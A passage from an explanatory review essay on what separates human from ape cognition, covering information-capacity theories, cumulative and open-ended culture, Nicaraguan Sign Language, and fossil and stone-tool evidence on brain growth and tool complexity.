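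Stefano Ghirlanda, Johan Lind and Magnus Enquist suggest that people differ from other animals in something more basic, an accurate memory for the order of events. An animal without it would have trouble with sentences, long recipes and complicated plans. In 2023 their group reported that bonobos had great difficulty telling a blue square followed by a yellow one from the reverse, even after thousands of trials, whereas people learn this almost at once. But Kanzi showed some sensitivity to word order, and capuchin monkeys have learned to touch nine pictures in a fixed sequence. Animals can learn an order with enough practice, so the difference looks like one of degree.

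Cantlon and Piantadosi argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) that differences of degree explain the whole gap between ape and human intelligence. They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory, attention and learning. They call the rival theories "silver bullets", and object that each explains a particular skill but not the rest. For example, a special ability for grammar would not help much with tools or arithmetic. A separate adaptation for every skill would cover everything, but only because a theorist can add another whenever one is needed.

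A small increase in working memory can make a new kind of thought possible. Recognising the pattern ABAB, for example, requires holding four items in mind. Comparing relations requires at least three, because two items have only one relation between them and there is nothing to compare it with. Three items have three relations, which form three pairs, and four items have six relations, which form 15 pairs. A mind that became able to hold one or two more items could therefore start to compare relations without a new mechanism for doing so.

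The theory makes three predictions. The first is that animals should have some success even on tests of supposedly human abilities. Most of the evidence since 2008 fits this, but it is weak support because any theory of gradual evolution predicts the same. The second is that people should outperform animals on simple memory and learning. The bonobos' trouble with coloured squares supports this, but Ayumu's performance doesn't. The third is that small increases in capacity should lead to large changes in what a mind can learn. The arithmetic shows that this is possible, but nobody has measured capacity in apes and people on one scale and shown that the difference is the size the theory requires.

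Cantlon and Piantadosi say that the human brain gained capacity through denser neurons, but the available counts suggest that neurons are more widely spaced in the human cortex than in the chimpanzee cortex. The theory would be more plausible if it relied on the number of neurons instead, or perhaps the number of connections. Even then, the shape experiments would be hard to explain, because crows noticed regular shapes and baboons did not, although a crow has fewer than half as many neurons as a baboon in the comparable part of its brain.

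Penn and colleagues argued that extra capacity could not be enough, partly because it is hard to get a simulated network of neurons to keep roles apart from the things that fill them. That argument was weakened in 2023, when Taylor Webb, Hongjing Lu and Holyoak, one of Penn's original colleagues, reported that GPT-3, a language model with no such separation built in, matched or beat university students on matrix puzzles written out as digits. GPT-3 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which no ape has done, so the result shows that a large general learner can acquire this kind of reasoning, but not that human ancestors acquired it that way.

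The two kinds of theory may both be partly right. Laland and Seed (2021) suggest in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* that people may differ from other species in how their abilities combine, even if each ability exists in some form in another species. A somewhat better memory, more readiness to copy and a longer childhood would each help a child make use of the others. Tests of one ability at a time would then find mostly modest differences, as many of the tests in this section did, and would miss much of what separates a six-year-old from a chimpanzee.

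## Studies of culture: how a small difference in ability could yield a large one in accomplishment

A six-year-old knows thousands of words, almost all of them learned from other people. An engineer who designs a rocket likewise starts from algebra, metallurgy and drawings that others worked out. According to the cultural account, people achieve more than apes mainly because they copy one another well enough for knowledge to build up over generations. A modest difference in the ability to learn from others could then produce an enormous difference in accomplishment. There is very good evidence that human accomplishment depends on knowledge passed down from others, but much less that copying is the main ability apes lack.

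### The ratchet

In the 1990s the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet, which lets a wheel turn forwards but not back. Someone improves a hammer, others copy the improvement accurately, and the next inventor starts from the better hammer. Many animals learn from one another, but Tomasello argued that they copy too loosely to keep improvements. He credited humans' ability to keep them to accurate imitation, teaching and language. Researchers use the term cumulative culture for learned behaviour that improves over generations until no individual could have invented it alone.

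In *The cultural niche*, the anthropologists Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) use this idea to argue that intelligence is not the main explanation of human success. They accept that the average person probably plans and reasons about causes better than the average chimpanzee, but they think no person is clever enough to work out alone how to live, even as a forager.

One of their examples is the bow of the Central Inuit, who live in the Canadian Arctic. The Inuit had no springy wood, only driftwood, horn and antler. A short bow made of these snaps if it is thick, so they made bows that were thin from front to back and wide near the middle, with tips that curved away from the archer. They then added a web of sinew along the back, because sinew resists stretching. They lashed it on because their glues probably would not have held in the damp cold. A hunter also needed layered caribou-skin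 clothing, a snow house, a lamp that burned seal fat, and a harpoon with a detachable head.

Such a design can improve without anyone understanding it. A hunter who copies every feature of the best archer's bow gets the useful features along with the useless ones. Accidents also help improve designs. Boyd and colleagues describe how hunters in West Greenland could not shoot from kayaks, because a kayak veered off course as soon as the hunter put down his paddle to aim. In 1824 a respected hunter, Jens Reimer, fastened a wooden plate to his stern in imitation of a ship's rudder. It worked badly, but younger men copied it, made even cruder versions, and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates kept the kayaks straight, and hunters refined them over the next 50 years.

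In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues produced a similar result in a laboratory. Students adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, and each passed their last settings to the next student in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the later students understood the physics no better than the first.

Copying without understanding can even be safer than copying only the steps that make sense. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe, but the bitter taste disappears before the harmful traces do. A cook who dropped every step that seemed pointless would slowly poison her family. When an adult opens a puzzle box with some obviously useless actions, children tend to copy everything, while chimpanzees mostly skip the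 useless ones. Copying everything makes the children less efficient with the box, but the same habit would protect them when preparing manioc.

### Why copying is not enough

Boyd and colleagues use a model that Alan Rogers published in 1988 to explain why copying alone doesn't benefit a species, even though it lets many animals use a discovery that only one had to make. Suppose some animals learn for themselves, which takes time and effort, and others copy an animal chosen at random. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy learners, so they get good information without that effort and leave more offspring. As copiers become common, they increasingly copy one another, and their information goes out of date when the environment changes. Copiers keep spreading until the harm from outdated information equals the benefit of avoiding the effort of learning. At that point, the average animal does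 no better than it would in a population without copying.

Copying raises the average only if it also improves what there is to copy. Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways this could happen. Individuals may learn for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. They may add small improvements to what they copied. Or they may compare several people and copy the most successful. All three require some judgement, so even in this account copying works only in combination with other abilities.

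### Starving in a land of seals

Boyd and colleagues' best-known evidence comes from explorers. In 1845 the British naval officer Sir John Franklin set out with two ships and three years' food to find a sea route north of Canada. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island. According to Boyd in *Culture*, all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a place where the Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He asked the local Netsilik Inuit to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dog sleds, and his crew fared well.

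The comparison is imperfect, because Amundsen had only six men with him, while 105 of Franklin's were still alive when they abandoned the ships in 1848, many of them probably ill. Boyd and colleagues call the Central Inuit's territory unproductive even by Arctic standards, and Inuit groups there were small, so even a hundred expert hunters arriving together might have gone hungry. Still, the sailors had ample time to learn to hunt seals through the ice and evidently never did, although they had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik.

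The history of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland is better evidence. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. Visitors in 1853 and 1861 found a community without kayaks, bows or fishing spears. For 40 years, these intelligent people remembered the tools but failed to reinvent them, and so they could not hunt caribou. In about 1862, migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their shrinking population began to grow.

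These cases show that intelligence isn't enough without inherited knowledge. But everyone in them was human, so they don't show that such knowledge is enough without human intelligence. A sailor whom the Netsilik had adopted as a baby would have grown up to hunt seals, but a chimpanzee raised the same way would not.

### Tasmania's lost tools

Tasmania is a more famous but more doubtful case. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 people had one of the simplest toolkits on record, with about two dozen kinds of item. Archaeologists find bone tools and fish bones in older deposits, but neither in those from the last few thousand years. In 2004 Joseph Henrich proposed that the population had become too small to maintain difficult skills.

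In his model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky and surpass it, and a larger population has more lucky learners. The average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of people. Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). A skill with α/β = 7 requires about 620 people, and one with α/β = 9 requires about 4,550. An isolated population of 4,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

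Nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian skill, and critics dispute almost every other part of the argument. Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the toolkit was adequate for the way Tasmanians lived. Bone points may have been used to sew warm clothes, which mattered less after the Ice Age, and seals and shellfish may have provided more food for the effort than fish. Tasmanians also seem to have begun using canoes to reach offshore islands during the period of supposed decline. The count of two dozen tools comes from records that colonists made while they were destroying Tasmanian society.

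In 2016 Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues criticized the general theory. Henrich's result depends on learners being able to find and copy the most skilled person on the island. If children mostly learn from their parents, population size matters much less. Comparisons of living societies have also produced mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger Pacific island populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones. Among hunter-gatherers, however, Collard and others have found that the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of tools better than population size does. Tasmanians may have lost knowledge, but they may equally have stopped making things they no longer needed.

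### Children, chimpanzees and a box with three stages

Experimenters can at least control what their subjects need and know. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues gave the same puzzle box to chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The animals got carrot, apple and then grapes, while the children got increasingly large stickers. Because each stage built on the last, a group could improve on its earlier solution.

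Of the 33 chimpanzees, four reached the second stage and one reached the third. Two capuchins reached the second stage. The team also trained one female in each of four other chimpanzee groups to solve all three stages and then returned her to her group, but this made little difference. Of the 35 children, 15 reached the third stage.

The children also helped one another more than the animals did. Dean and colleagues counted 23 occasions when a child taught another, for example by telling them which button to push, and 215 when a child gave away a sticker. They saw no teaching and no voluntary gifts of food among the animals. Every child who reached the third stage had received teaching or gifts or had mostly copied others' actions, while seven of the eight who never opened the box had neither done nor received any of these. The team concluded that the children succeeded because of teaching,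 imitation and generosity. It found no sign that theft, bullying or inattention to low-ranking inventors had held the animals back.

In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) gave the box to 35 children one at a time, with nobody to copy, which provided the comparison that the first study lacked.

| Subjects | Time with the box | Reached the third stage |
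|---|---|---|
| Children in groups | 2.5 hours per group | 15 of 35 |
| Children alone | Up to 20 minutes each | 9 of 35 |
| Chimpanzees in groups, no trained demonstrator | 30 hours per group | 1 of 33 |
| Capuchins in a group | 53 hours | None of about 20 |

Children in groups did better on average, mainly because more of them got started. The difference at the third stage, 15 against 9, could easily be due to chance. So the experiment with the box did not test whether children can accumulate something beyond what one child could invent.

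The result also weakens the cultural account in a way that Reindl and colleagues do not discuss. A quarter of the children, working alone, solved a problem within 20 minutes that almost no chimpanzee solved in 30 hours, even though the chimpanzees could watch their companions. This looks like a difference in individual problem-solving, though it might partly reflect experience, since nursery children know about buttons and dials. Motivation may matter too. In National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner asked whether the children would have been so easy-going if they had been working for candy. She added that chimpanzees may take longer to invent things.

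Young children also don't readily accumulate improvements. In *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect*, Reindl and Tennie (2018) had chains of children work on an open-ended building task, and the later children did not progress beyond what a child could do alone. But when Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had chains of adults fold paper aeroplanes, the later planes flew further, even if people saw only their predecessors' finished planes. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* takes this as evidence that hominins could have accumulated some skills before they taught as modern people do, though teaching helps with harder ones.

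### Learning what none could invent

Until recently, many researchers thought that apes learn from others only what they could have discovered on their own, though watching another ape saves time. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes captive chimpanzees that reinvented most of a set of tool methods without a demonstrator.

Two experiments published in March 2024 count against it. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) tested 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, pull open a drawer, and hold it open while putting the ball inside. None worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill. The way it spread suggested that they had learned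 by watching.

Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bumblebees. A bee had to push aside a blue tab and then a red one to reach sugar water. Untrained colonies given 12 or 24 days never managed it. The bees trained as demonstrators learned only because the researchers first gave them an extra reward for pushing the blue tab. Five of 15 bees that foraged beside a demonstrator then learned both steps without that extra reward.

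If a bumblebee can learn what it could not invent, that ability can't be what makes human culture special. But in both experiments people supplied the invention, whereas in the wild one animal has to find the solution first. Seeing a solution is also not always enough to learn it. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that four sanctuary chimpanzees saw people make and use sharp stone flakes, under six different conditions, and none learned to do it. With only four animals, all adults, the study can't rule out that a young chimpanzee would.

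Nut cracking is the obvious test in the wild, because some chimpanzee communities do it and others do not. In 2022 Kathelijne Koops and colleagues reported on a community in Guinea that does not crack nuts, although one a few kilometres away does. They left stones and oil-palm nuts in the forest, later added palm fruit and nuts already cracked open, and finally tried a second kind of nut. Chimpanzees visited and sometimes inspected the materials, but none cracked a nut. Koops and colleagues inferred that chimpanzees learn the skill from each other. However, the visitors showed little interest in the nuts, and an invention that one animal in a thousand makes would rarely appear in such a test. Some captive orangutans have worked out on their own how to crack nuts with wooden hammers.

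Chimpanzees in the Congo basin use more complicated tool sets. They push a stout stick into the ground to open a tunnel to a termite nest, then fish through it with a thin stem whose end they have frayed into a brush. In 2024 Cassandra Gunasekaram, Andrea Migliano and colleagues compared behaviour at 35 study sites with genetic traces of past migration. Populations that had exchanged more migrants were more likely to share complex tool sets, while simpler habits were less closely linked to migration. This would be expected if simple tools are easy to reinvent and complex ones spread with migrating females. However, the finding is only a correlation, and connected populations may also have similar food.

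### From "cumulative" to "open-ended"

Other animals' traditions can improve as well. In 2017 Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro flew homing pigeons in pairs, each time replacing the more experienced bird with a novice, and the routes became more direct over successive replacements. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces this in a simulation whose birds have no sophisticated thought or communication. In *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate*, baboons copied patterns of squares on a screen, and each baboon's copies, including the errors, became the patterns for the next to copy. The patterns became more regular and easier to copy.

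Whether these count as cumulative culture depends on the definition. Some researchers require only that a tradition improve as it passes between individuals. Others also require that the result be beyond what one individual could invent. Pigeons' routes meet the first definition but probably not the second, because one bird might find a direct route home by itself.

Distinguishing cumulative culture from open-ended culture avoids much of this dispute. Borg, Buskell and colleagues (2022), in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, argue that several species accumulate improvements but only human culture keeps producing new things without a fixed limit. A pigeon's route can't get better than a straight line, while a wheel can become part of a cart, a pulley, a clock or a turbine. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman made the same case in 2024, calling human culture "uniquely open-ended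 rather than uniquely cumulative". They suggest that people can imagine long sequences of actions with goals nested inside other goals, so there is always another possible combination.

Chimpanzee archaeology fits the idea that chimpanzee culture has a limit. In 2007 Julio Mercader and colleagues described nut-cracking stones from the Taï forest that are about 4,300 years old and look much like the ones chimpanzees use there today, some 170 generations later. But slow growth looks like no growth over a short enough period, and human tools also stayed similar for far longer than 4,300 years. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, remark that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals that don't learn culturally.

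### An illustrative model

Simple arithmetic shows how a small difference in copying could separate a limited culture from an open-ended one. The numbers here are invented for illustration, not measured. In each generation a population adds *a* new skills from scratch, keeps a fraction *f* of its old skills, and derives *b* new skills from each old one. If S is the stock of skills, then

S in the next generation = a + (f + b) × S

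When f + b is less than 1, losses eventually balance gains and the stock settles at a / (1 − f − b), but when f + b is greater than 1, the stock grows without limit. In the table, the stock starts at zero and b is 0.05, so 20 old skills yield one new one.

| Share of old skills kept (f) | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8a | 20a | 20a | 20a |
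| 0.94 | 10a | 63a | 100a | 100a |
| 0.96 | 10a | 170a | 2.1 million a | No limit |

After ten generations, an observer could hardly tell the three populations apart. After a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years, one has about 20,000 times as many skills as another that forgets only 2% more per generation.

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated a more detailed version. Each group started with two simple traits out of a possible ten. At each step, it invented another simple trait, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. After 5,000 steps, the rate of loss explained 75% of the variation in how rich the cultures had become. The rate of combination explained 30% and modification about 10%, while invention from scratch made no detectable difference. Culture built up only if losses made up no more than half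 of all events, and it was far richer at 40% than at 50%.

The threshold at one half follows from how Lewis and Laland set up their main simulation. Each event either adds a trait or removes one, so a group gains traits on average only if fewer than half of the events are losses. If 40% are losses, the group should gain 0.2 traits per event, or about 1,000 over the whole run. In a second set of simulations they varied the rates independently, and loss still mattered most. But they assumed that better copying means fewer losses and did not simulate copying itself. They also note that nobody has measured how accurately any species copies.

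Both models also leave out limits that could stop the growth. For example, one person can remember only so much, so a large stock of skills needs specialists or writing. In the simple model, only the sum f + b matters, so cleverer individuals could produce the same take-off as more faithful copiers. A population that keeps 94% of its skills would also pass the threshold if it derived 0.07 new skills from each old one instead of 0.05.

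### Where did good copying come from?

If people have culture because they copy, teach and talk, those abilities still need to be explained. Herrmann and colleagues found that toddlers were much better than chimpanzees at copying a solution, so some of the difference appears early in life. Selection for better copying may have been hard to start, because copying well is of little use when nobody nearby knows anything worth copying.

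In simulations from *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, large brains and social learning evolve together under a wide range of conditions if most individuals already copy and more than 85% of what they copy survives. If individuals start out learning alone, which is more plausible, that figure has to be close to 100%. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* describes a model in which copying is useful only at a middling level of ability. Less capable individuals behave too unreliably to be worth copying, and very capable ones don't need to copy. Both results come from models rather than measurements of real animals, but they suggest that hominins needed some individual competence before culture could help them much.

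Culture may then have improved the ways people pass it on. *Cultural evolution of teaching* argues that people have no inborn ability to teach and learn how from their own teachers, which would explain why teaching varies so much between societies. According to *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, genetic changes probably improved early hominins' language and understanding of one another, while compulsory schooling came only with industrialization. Social life may also have mattered. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, stress that foragers move often between camps and live with many unrelated people, so good ideas can spread. Gabora (2024), in *How Does Culture Evolve?*, thinks that individual minds had to change first. On her account, larger brains stored memories in finer detail, so one thought could prompt another without an outside cue.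 This is plausible but speculative, and she links a later step to *FOXP2*, for which the evidence of recent selection has not held up.

### Children who made a language

Language is the ability that is hardest to explain if people get their abilities mainly by copying. Until the late 1970s, most deaf children in Nicaragua lived apart from one another and communicated with their families through homemade gestures. Then new schools in the capital, Managua, brought hundreds of them together. The teachers taught lip-reading and spoken Spanish, without much success. On the playground and the bus, the children pooled their gestures and developed a new language, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language, which they could not have copied because nobody yet knew it.

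In 2004, Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek compared successive groups of signers. They asked people to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a hill. Hearing Nicaraguans gestured the rolling and the descent in one movement, and the oldest deaf signers mostly did the same. Those who had joined the community later, as young children, usually used one sign for rolling and another for going down. So children had split the gesture into parts that the adults around them had not separated, and separate signs, like words, can be combined in new ways.

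The Nicaraguan case is evidence that both innate ability and culture matter. Children evidently bring something to language that they don't get from copying. When chimpanzees who knew signs lived together, an infant called Loulis picked up about 50 signs from them, but no grammar developed. Yet isolated deaf Nicaraguans had not created a full language either. Creating one took a community and more than one generation of children, each building on what the last had done.

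Language also affected how people did on tests of other abilities. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Senghas reported that many of the oldest signers, who were adults and had few signs for thinking or knowing, failed simple tests of false belief. Two years later, after learning such signs from younger people, they did better. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied Nicaraguan adults who had never learned any conventional language. They had jobs and handled money, but they could not reliably match the number of objects in a set if it had more than three. An ability that seems inborn may therefore come partly from what a society passes down.

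### Reasoning and culture together

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), the psychologist Steven Pinker proposed that reasoning, cooperation and language evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Someone who works out how to trap an animal gains more from the discovery if he can trade it for other knowledge, and he keeps it after telling a friend. Language is more useful to people who have discoveries to share and trust each other enough to share them.

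Pinker quotes an account of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon smoking an armadillo out of its burrow. They knew which insects gather at an occupied burrow and which old termite nests give the thickest smoke. After they had dug several holes without finding the animal, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened through the ground for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. The hunters combined traditional knowledge with techniques they made up on the spot.

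Boyd and colleagues object that Pinker overrates what people understand. Fijian women, for example, avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which protects them from toxins, but they give quite different reasons for doing so. But Pinker's view requires only that some people sometimes reason well enough to improve what they inherited, as several people in the kayak story do. He gives culture too small a part in evolution, but he is probably right that individual ability also had to improve. Otherwise it is hard to explain why lone children beat chimpanzees at the puzzle box, or why apes raised in human homes learn so little of what people know.

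The two explanations are also compatible in the illustrative model, where better copying raises f and better reasoning raises b. With f = 0.93 and b = 0.03, a population's stock of skills would settle at 25a. Raising f alone to 0.95 would increase it to 50a, and raising b alone to 0.06 would increase it to 100a. With both changes, the stock would grow without limit.

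## Fossils and artefacts: the order and pace of the changes

Better copying, better reasoning and larger brains could have come in any order, and tests of living apes and people cannot establish which. Fossils and artefacts provide datable evidence of some of the intermediate stages.

### A dated sequence

| Years ago | Fossil or artefact | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | *Sahelanthropus*, possibly an upright walker | about 370 cm³ |
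| 4.4 million | *Ardipithecus*, which climbed trees and probably also walked upright | about 300 cm³ |
| 3.7 million | Footprints of upright walkers in Tanzania, probably *Australopithecus* | about 450 cm³ |
| 3.3 million | Oldest known stone tools, at Lomekwi in Kenya | maker unknown |
| 2.8 million | Oldest known *Homo*, a jaw from Ethiopia | unknown; 500 to 800 cm³ in later skulls of early *Homo* |
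| 2 million | *Homo erectus* | from about 550 cm³ in early skulls to over 1,200 cm³ in late ones |
| 1.95 million | Oldest known handaxes, in Ethiopia | |
| 500,000 to 300,000 | Prepared-core tools and stone points fixed to handles | about 1,200 cm³ |
| 300,000 | Early *Homo sapiens* in Morocco | 1,300 to 1,400 cm³ |
| 11,500 | Farming | about 1,350 cm³ |
| 5,300 | Writing | the same |
| 57 | The Moon landing | the same |

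Hominins walked upright for at least two million years while their brains stayed about the size of an ape's. Many anatomists of the early twentieth century had expected the brain to change first. This expectation helped the Piltdown hoaxer fool them for 40 years with a human skull and an orangutan's jaw, passed off as one fossil in 1912.

Stone tools also came before large brains. The oldest skulls that clearly held a brain larger than an ape's are about two million years old, over a million years younger than the Lomekwi tools. The *Homo erectus* brain eventually averaged about 1,000 cm³. *Exploring the Psychological Basis for Transitions in the Archaeological Record* (Gabora and Smith, 2019) describes this as at least twice the size of a living great ape's brain and three quarters the size of a modern human's.

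Once hominins could flake stone, they apparently never stopped. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in time between the dated African sites of the Oldowan, the early flaking tradition, and found none long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the skill. Either each generation learned the skill from the last, or it was so easy to reinvent that losing it would leave no visible gap.

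In the table, the time between entries shrinks from over a million years to a few thousand. That could partly reflect the choice of entries, since people listing milestones tend to pick more of the recent ones. To measure the pace properly, researchers have to count changes the same way in every period.

### How brains grew

Over millions of years, brains may enlarge gradually within each species, or they may stay the same size within a species and jump in size when a new one appears, a pattern biologists call punctuated equilibrium. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tried to tell the two patterns apart using 285 skulls from the past seven million years.

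They split the date of every skull into two parts. If a species has skulls from 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9 million years ago, its average date is 1.2 million, and the individual skulls are 300,000 years early, on the average, and 300,000 years late. In simplified form, the model is

log(brain volume) = a + b₁ × (average date of the species) + b₂ × (skull's distance from that average) + terms for body mass

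A positive b₁ means that later species had larger brains for their body size, and a positive b₂ means that later members of the same species did. Related species resemble one another because they share ancestors, so the model has to account for the hominin family tree. That tree is uncertain, so the team ran the model on 1,000 possible versions. For each run, the team also drew a new date for every skull from its possible range and could reassign disputed skulls among the species that experts have proposed for them.

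After allowing for body mass, Püschel and colleagues found a clear trend towards larger brains within species but none between them. Brains also grew faster within later species than within earlier ones. Neither finding changed much in any of the team's 24 versions of the analysis, including one that treated two late species with small brains separately. The team thinks the acceleration fits a feedback in which larger brains favoured richer culture, technology or language, which in turn favoured larger brains.

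The finding concerns brain size relative to body size. New species with larger bodies also had larger brains, so absolute brain volume could still have jumped when such a species appeared. Body mass is the weakest part of the data. The team had no body-mass estimate for 184 of the 285 individuals and gave each a random value from the range for its species. A straight line fitted to a few dozen skulls also can't distinguish steady growth from several short bursts within one species. Still, the result is strong evidence against the idea that brains grew only when new species arose.

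Hominin brains grew slowly on average, from 450 cm³ in *Australopithecus* 3.2 million years ago to 1,350 cm³ about 300,000 years ago. That is a gain of 900 cm³ in some 116,000 generations, or about eight cubic millimetres per generation. The brains of people alive today commonly differ by more than 100 cm³. Very weak selection could therefore have produced the whole increase, even if growth was several times faster than average in some periods.

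### Counting the steps in a stone tool

The best attempt to measure technology over the same period is Paige and Perreault's *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (2024), which counts the separate steps that toolmakers needed. The sample covers 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*.

Jonathan Paige had developed the count in his dissertation, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022). He listed 33 possible steps, such as turning the stone, striking it with a soft hammer, heating it to make it flake better, or grinding an edge. He then read published descriptions of tools and waste flakes and recorded which steps each toolmaking sequence included, counting a step once however often the toolmaker repeated it. A codebook set out what evidence was enough for each step, so that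 another researcher could repeat the count.

He needed a baseline for how many steps are possible without cumulative culture. Chimpanzees at Taï crack nuts in two steps, using a hammer and using an anvil. Those in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, make brush-tipped termite probes in up to six. In an experiment that gave another baseline, Mark Moore and Yinika Perston struck large flakes from randomly chosen places on a stone, with no plan for its final shape. Some of the stones ended up looking like handaxes or prepared cores, and the longest sequence had five steps. The 2024 study added a baseline from tools made by people with no experience of flaking stone.

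| Tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Baselines | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

Paige and Perreault place the start of cumulative culture about 600,000 years ago, in the Middle Pleistocene, because the complexity of tools then rose far above the baseline and kept increasing. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) adds that regular hearths, log structures and tools with handles also date from the Middle Pleistocene. The most elaborate toolmaking sequence in the dissertation, for blades made in Finland about 10,000 years ago, has 19 steps.

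That late date depends on how one interprets the middle period. In his dissertation, Paige treated sequences of seven steps, one more than a chimpanzee's termite probe takes, as a sign that cumulative culture was developing before two million years ago. The published study gives that small excess less weight. Gabora suggests that the change from simple flakes to handaxes, more than a million years before the late date, was perhaps the first significant leap in cumulative culture. A handaxe takes far more skill to make than a simple flake, but a count of steps barely reflects that difference.

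The dissertation had only 12 sequences older than about 800,000 years, compared with 28 from the rest of the Pleistocene. The larger sample is more likely to include an extreme case, but its size alone doesn't explain why the median also doubled, from 5 steps to 10.

Some later methods grew out of earlier ones. In prepared-core methods, the best known of which is Levallois, the toolmaker shapes a block of stone by removing many small flakes, then detaches the finished tool with one blow. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* describes an intermediate form from Jaljulia in Israel, where toolmakers struck a single large flake from an existing handaxe. *The measurement, evolution, and neural representation of action grammars of human behavior* compares modern replicas of tools from about 2.5 million and 500,000 years ago. The people making the replicas used the same basic actions for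 both, but the later tools required more complex sequences.

Stone flaking may also have needed better teaching over time. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, assessed how people would have had to pass on each of 103 practices from the Palaeolithic, the period before farming. They conclude that by 600,000 years ago hominins could explain things to one another, perhaps with both gestures and words, and that the crucial period for modern language was between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. These dates depend on how hard modern archaeologists judge each practice is to learn, which the two researchers acknowledge could introduce bias.

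### What the record leaves out

Archaeologists rely on stone because it lasts. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, said in Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago* that people may have made complex wooden structures, ropes or nets much earlier without leaving a trace. Chance finds suggest that much is missing. In 2023 Larry Barham and colleagues described two logs from Kalambo Falls in Zambia, one notched to fit over the other, which had survived for 476,000 years in waterlogged ground. No one had expected carpentry that early, and nobody can tell whether it was new then or already old.

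Speech leaves even less evidence. The bones of the throat and ear can show roughly what sounds a hominin could make or hear, but not whether it used grammar. Archaeologists therefore infer language from objects that seem to require it, such as beads or elaborate tools. This inference depends on the assumption that nobody could have made these objects without language.

Simple artefacts are also poor evidence of simple minds. The Tasmanians had a very small toolkit but the same kind of brain as everyone else. Colagè and d'Errico cite work by Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes on African foragers who move camp often and use materials that decay. These foragers have rich symbolic lives, but an archaeologist digging up their camps in 50,000 years might find almost no sign of this.

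### Was there a human revolution?

*Homo sapiens* had settled in Europe by about 45,000 years ago. Within several thousand years, people there were carving ivory figures, painting caves, wearing beads and making many specialised tools from bone and stone. Archaeologists called this change the human revolution. Richard Klein proposed that a mutation about 50,000 years ago had reorganised the brain, perhaps making fully modern language possible. If he were right, this mutation would be the best candidate for a sudden jump in underlying ability.

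Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected the idea in their 2000 paper *The revolution that wasn't*. They argued that researchers had mistaken the arrival of people in Europe for the origin of modern behaviour. In Africa, the supposed signs of the revolution appeared one by one, in different places, over more than 200,000 years.

Many later finds support them. In 2018 Brooks and colleagues reported prepared-core tools about 300,000 years old from Olorgesailie in Kenya, together with pigments and volcanic glass carried from tens of kilometres away. Shell beads from Bizmoune Cave in Morocco are at least 142,000 years old. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, someone used ochre to draw a crosshatched pattern on a stone about 73,000 years ago. Outside Africa, a hand stencil in Sulawesi, Indonesia, is at least 67,800 years old, far older than any known painting by *Homo sapiens* in Europe.

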